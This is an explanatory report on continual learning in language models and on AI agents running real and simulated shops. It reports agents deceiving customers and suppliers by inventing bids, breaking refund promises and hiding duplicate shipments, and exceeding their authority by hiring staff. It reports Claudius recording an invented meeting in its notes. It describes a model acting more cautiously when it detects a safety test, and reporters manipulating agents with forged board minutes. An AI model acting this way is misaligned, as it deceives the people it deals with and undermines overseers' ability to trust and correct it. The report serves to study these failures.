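These results give only a rough answer to the question in the study's title, which is when a system has to change its weights. Notes are enough when someone can state the lesson and the harness can bring it up at the right moment. Changing the weights works better when one model has to combine several skills, or when the model is too weak to do the task even with advice. The evidence comes mainly from an 8B model and very brief training, with about 16 weight updates per stage. Those updates had to be small, because a learning rate of 0.00001 ruined the model within about one stage of ordinary fine-tuning on the three domains. The researchers used a tenth of that rate, which protected the model but may also explain why fine-tuning taught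 it so little in some of the tests.

### What companies have deployed

Most products that remember a user do so without changing the model's weights. Claude's memory, for instance, is a separate database of information from earlier chats, which the model reads much as it would an attached file, Transformer explains. Google's Vertex AI platform lets business customers train LoRA modules for Gemini. Each module takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, so a customer can have its own without paying for a whole model. Transformer notes that this approach suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

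Every five hours, Cursor trains a new version of its Composer model on users' reactions, which is closer to continual learning. Coding suits this approach because users judge the model's edits all day by keeping or undoing them. This feedback is much harder to collect from someone who asks for advice and then closes the window.

The founders of the startup Engram plan to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that it knows the company as a long-serving employee would, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Google's Titans design places a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the small network whenever it receives surprising input. Google later built HOPE, a model with between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, some of which change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the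 publication Transformer that such designs probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests didn't show whether HOPE could learn new skills in real use.

Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Published tests from the middle of the year don't support this optimism. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests systems that take in new information through retraining, retrieval, memory or long inputs. The benchmark checks whether a system can do more than repeat a new fact, for example by dropping an outdated belief or using the fact when a question only hints at it. The paper reports systematic shortcomings.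 An assistant with this kind of problem might recite a client's new address but still book a meeting at the old office.

### Why developers avoid learning during use

Even if the methods worked well, developers would have reasons to keep the weights fixed between releases, most obviously testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if a model's weights kept changing as people used it, its safety report would gradually lose its value without anyone deciding to change the model.

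In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant refuses to explain a security flaw, and the user replies that they are a professional who needs the information. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who say this are telling the truth. A model that learns from users' satisfaction will be rewarded for giving in almost every time, and will soon give in to the other five as well. The original test results for its refusals will then be out of date, even though nobody has attacked the model. In another scenario, the model learns to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously during them than in normal use. More frequent testing could widen this gap, because the model would also learn from the tests.

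These scenarios are arguments rather than experimental results, and they apply most strongly to a model that changes with every conversation. A company that releases a new version every five hours can still test each fixed version, though it has little time to do so. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it is evaluated again, recording what it learned, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. It also hopes that researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind a refusal are still in place, but the available methods mostly examine models that don't change. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) similarly points out that many alignment training methods assume a single fixed model.

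Updating a model's weights with what it learns from users can also store their personal information. If an assistant learns from one customer's contract and the same weights serve everybody, details of that contract might appear in an answer to another customer. Replay, the best protection against forgetting, makes privacy harder to protect because it requires the company to keep old conversations that it might otherwise delete.

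Learning from users also gives strangers a way to change the model. The July 2026 study warns that someone could feed chosen data to a model that updates quickly and steer it towards false or harmful beliefs. An attacker can also plant a false note in an ordinary memory, but the damage is usually limited to whoever shares it.

Giving each user separate weights would contain both problems, but it would be expensive. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so a million copies would take up 16 million gigabytes. Leading models are much larger. A company also saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights together, which it can't do if everyone has a different copy. Giving each user an added module with 1% as many weights, instead of a full copy, would reduce storage to 160 megabytes per user, but the company would still have to train,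 test and store a million modules.

Sharing one model is cheaper, but training it on everyone's corrections will tend to teach it the majority's habits. Users with other preferences would still need a note or a prompt.

### The dispute over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, started a long debate with an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models to help produce the show, and rated their work on tasks such as choosing clips at five out of ten. He thought the main obstacle was that models don't learn from experience, rather than a lack of raw intelligence. A human editor gets better over six months by noticing what Patel and the audience like, while a model starts every session with the same abilities.

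To explain why notes wouldn't fix this, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions, no student would learn to play. Patel admitted that models pick up his taste during a session, but said they lose that understanding when it ends. In his experience, summaries leave out too much. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

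Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that a model needs access to the records of somebody's work, an input long enough to hold them, and enough ability to use them, but doesn't have to learn the way people do. He said hardly anyone gives a model this much information. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to only about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once, but he had never tried giving it all to one. He expected better memory in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation around 2027.

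Others accepted the problem but thought retraining could solve it sooner. In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people also learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He argued that models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but can gradually improve on both. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks.

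Patel's claim that notes can't produce real improvement now looks too strong. Fixed models learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games from their own notes and reasoning, and the Gmail agent did better with a playbook. But those lessons were easy to put into words. A note like "click the menu before renaming the label" works well, but "cut this joke half a second earlier" may not help with the next joke. None of the experiments tests a skill like an editor's taste, so they don't settle whether the saxophone argument holds for the kind of knowledge Polanyi described.

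*Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 test in which agents work through related tasks and can carry over what they learn, such as the layout of a program or an opponent's strategy, partly supports Lambert's side. Leaving the earlier work in the model's input worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. That fits Lambert's confidence in long inputs, and also Patel's complaint that notes and summaries lose something important. In July, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* showed the same average gain from experience, 0.241, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain record and with the more elaborate Claude Code harness. The plain record cost $30.43 and the harness cost $38.60.

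On the same benchmark, agents often relied too much on what they had just seen, or failed to use on one task what they had learned on another. A longer input doesn't solve that by itself. In the July 2026 study, DeepSeek V3.2 completed 17 of 20 five-step chains in an application for managing contacts but only one of 12 ten-step chains. The researchers attribute the drop to the harness having to summarise the record once it no longer fits in the model's input, which is what Patel complained about. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepts about eight times as much input but completed none of the ten-step chains. It was also much weaker on single steps, so it isn't a fair test of whether a longer input helps. Both models are old by December 2026, and newer ones would probably do better on the whole set.

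A participant in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that no amount of input text will help a model if the right explanation of a new situation lies far outside anything it can represent. The orbit model makes this somewhat plausible, because it predicted planets' motion well but kept fitting the wrong formulas for force. The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the argument, at least for games with simple rules, because the best models found those rules with their weights fixed.

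Frequent model releases improve general ability, but a new model lacks its predecessor's local knowledge unless the harness passes on the notes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that companies would have little reason to build whole practice environments to teach a model to browse the web or use Excel if they were close to a system that could learn such things at work. This is a fair point about how models learned in 2025, though a company might still prefer to teach a common skill once rather than have every customer's copy learn it separately.

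Patel's strongest argument may be about the number of examples a model needs. In June 2026, he estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything people see and do, and a trained model can learn a new pattern from a handful of examples in its input. But lasting changes to the weights seem to take a lot of data. The July 2026 study often got only small improvements from 500 examples per stage, and few people would want to correct 500 drafts for a new editor.

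Patel has also allowed for gradual progress, predicting on Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025 that companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that was a real step towards it, but that the human version might take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequent updates and the newer memory features fit the first part of that forecast. The second part is hard to check with tests like these, because the agents in them work through short, prepared tasks and nobody depends on them for months at a time.

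## An AI agent running a shop for months

In early 2025, a Claude model that staff called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents for safety, helped set up the shop and kept it stocked. Claudius served the same people day after day, so if it forgot a lesson, the same mistake could cost money again the next week. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month and lost money.

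### A fridge, a budget and some notes

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They included the machine's capacity, a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a note that Andon Labs would do physical work, such as restocking, for an hourly fee. The part that Anthropic has published contains no rule about discounts, haggling or jokes.

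Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers through the workplace chat program Slack. It could also email wholesalers, who were played by Andon Labs staff. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model's input, so Claudius had tools for saving notes, such as its balance and expected cash flow.

The agent did parts of the job well. When somebody wanted a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It started taking pre-orders after an employee suggested the idea, and it turned down orders for sensitive items.

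### What a shopkeeper takes for granted

One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 per six-pack online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. Its instructions didn't explain that a customer may lose interest without a quick answer, or that $85 is a huge margin for a shop that sells drinks at $3. But Claudius had been given the aim of making a profit, and it could have looked up the price.

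The shop lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others joined in. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, bought a lot of cubes and sold them at a loss. It lacked the rule of checking what something costs before naming a price, which is so basic that few employers would think to write it down.

Claudius also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, according to one employee. A staff discount makes sense when most customers are not staff, but here it cut prices for almost everyone. Claudius knew who its customers were but didn't connect that with the purpose of a discount. The discount lowered the average price by almost 25%, and at 25% off, any item with a markup of less than a third sells at a loss. For example, a snack that costs the shop $2.40 and is priced at $3 sells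 for $2.25.

Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests. This fits the discounts and the items it gave away, which ranged from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It doesn't explain the Irn-Bru, where the helpful answer would also have been profitable. It also doesn't explain why Claudius kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that it was free in the staff fridge next to the shop.

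### How the discounts came back

When the employee questioned offering a staff discount in a shop whose customers were mostly staff, Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius's weights didn't change, and newer messages would eventually have pushed the conversation out of the model's input. If nobody added the decision to the instructions, only the notes could have preserved it. Anthropic hasn't published the notes, so we can only infer what went wrong. Claudius may never have written the decision down, may not have checked its note when the next customer asked, or may have read the note and given the discount anyway.

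All of these are plausible given how similar agents behaved. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office machines and describes agents that gave customers false information, either because the facts had dropped out of their input or because they hadn't used a tool to check. Agents also gave discounts when their instructions explicitly told them not to. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026), a software developer, describes how Claude read its saved notes at the start of every conversation and still repeated the mistakes they warned against, including one bug that occurred five times. That is one person's account, but it matches what Andon Labs saw.

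Lack of space for notes is a less likely cause. In Vending-Bench, the simulated shop that Andon Labs built before the real one, models could save unlimited notes but still forgot orders and misread delivery schedules. According to a summary by Steel.dev, these breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was.

An agent's notes can also record events that never happened. At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to the staff and went back to work.

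### Newer models, procedures and a supervisor

The report on the second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had opened branches in New York and London. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Anthropic and Andon Labs had also changed much of what surrounded the model:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
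| Claudius had to research cost and delivery before answering a product request | Higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic; among the changes that helped most |
| The stock list always showed what Claudius had paid | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate figure |
| Customers could pay before Claudius placed an order | Less risk of unpaid orders; no separate figure |
| A second agent took over T-shirts, hats and other custom goods | Many of these products made a profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink |
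| A third agent supervised Claudius as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

In the first phase, Claudius would have had to remember that guessing at the price of tungsten had lost money to avoid repeating its mistake. In the second, the research procedure in its prompt required it to check prices every time, so it didn't need to remember. Anthropic compares such procedures to a company's institutional memory. But the shop improved largely because staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs learned from Claudius's experience. They noticed the mistake, worked out the rule and wrote it down.

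The supervisor, called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds and store credit cost the shop more than discounts do, because it gives up the whole price. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Seymour. The supervisor may not even have caused the drop in discounts, since better prompts also discouraged them and the staff had grown tired of asking.

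Claudius still accepted almost anything people told it. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It ended up announcing that a member of staff named Mihir was the actual chief executive, although most human shopkeepers would have known that they couldn't appoint their own boss. It also had no authority to hire anyone, but when somebody reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead. A 1958 US law forbids such contracts, though few human shopkeepers would have known that.

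Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, according to Futurism. The journalists talked it into giving away the console, the fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Adding a supervisor, Seymour, didn't prevent this. By the newspaper's account, a reporter presented forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit, and the second set-up soon failed too.

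### How much came from the model

Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and prompts throughout, so its reports can't show how much each contributed. The August 2025 report from Andon Labs provides a partial check, because some of its worst cases involve Claude Sonnet 4, a model used in the second phase. One agent held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the happy hour orders had brought in $40 and would cost about $493,345 to fill. It contacted Andon Labs and canceled the orders only after somebody asked whether the business could afford this.

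None of the agents in that report made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. A newer model wasn't enough by itself, which suggests that the procedures and tools accounted for much of the improvement in the second phase. Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped, but testing that would require running the shop with Sonnet 3.7 and the new procedures and tools, and no one has reported doing so.

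Simulation makes models easier to compare because each one runs the same imaginary business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. The table combines Andon Labs' September 2026 *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with its report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Results for the two oldest models come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

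| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

OpenAI's models more than quadrupled their result within a year, so better models can run this business better with the same equipment. Claude Opus 5 made slightly more than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 made less than either, though balances vary so much between runs that this drop could be chance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. No person has played through the year to test that estimate.

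### Simulated customers and real ones

In the simulation, suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds, but sales follow a formula. In the original benchmark, each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to a change in price. With an elasticity of 2, raising the price by 10% reduces sales by about 20%. A model can find a good price with a few trials and some arithmetic. But it could not have used the formula to predict that one joke about tungsten would set off a run on metal cubes, and the simulated customers don't try to deceive it with forged board minutes.

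Models that give too much away in an office tend to be ruthless in the simulation, where they are prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". Claude Opus 5 made up bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In September 2026, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and that Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from its suppliers. Saved procedures can evidently preserve bad habits as well as good ones. An owner who asks for profit assumes the shopkeeper will neither cheat people nor give away stock, but the models tended to miss one of these unstated expectations.

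Some models may behave this way because they suspect the business isn't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. Fable remembered the benchmark's paper, including the pricing formula. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but its low rank is weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

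### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget to open a store. SFist (2026) reported in April that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired people, but failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

A later episode resembles the return of the discounts, but here we know what was in the agent's memory. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, though it was still in memory. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded only with warnings and extra training, without looking up the policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended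 letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. A harness that displayed the policy whenever a worker clocked in late would probably have fixed this without a better model.

An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Canned tomatoes solve the spoilage problem, but they aren't what people expect in a fresh sandwich.

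Neither business had made a profit in the most recent reports. By early May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 in about three weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a local journalist's account of a store with no customers. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, so the losses are weaker evidence than the eggs. Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents think up and run real businesses. In early December, eight of the businesses on its page had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503.

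### What a new employee would have learned

All this evidence comes from a handful of shops with unusual customers. People at the AI companies that hosted the machines tried to trick the agents several times a day, which must have made the early results worse than they would be in an ordinary office. On the other hand, Andon Labs kept a person in charge of final purchases. When pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, nobody had to deliver the laptops.

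No human shopkeeper was tested with the same fridge, so any comparison with one is reasoning, not a finding. An ordinary new employee would probably have noticed the free Coke Zero on the first day. They might well have lost money on the first tungsten cube, but probably not on a whole batch. If they had told the entire office that the discounts were over, they would have remembered it a few days later, if only because going back on it would have been embarrassing. They would also have made other mistakes, and some people are even less able than a chatbot to refuse a colleague a favour.

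The employee would have learned most of this without writing anything down. After a month, they would also have known which colleagues were usually joking, who could be trusted to pay later and who had the authority to speak for the company. Anthropic could turn the tungsten lesson into a procedure because it fits into one sentence, but it would be much harder to write a procedure for telling whether someone who asks for a metal cube is serious.
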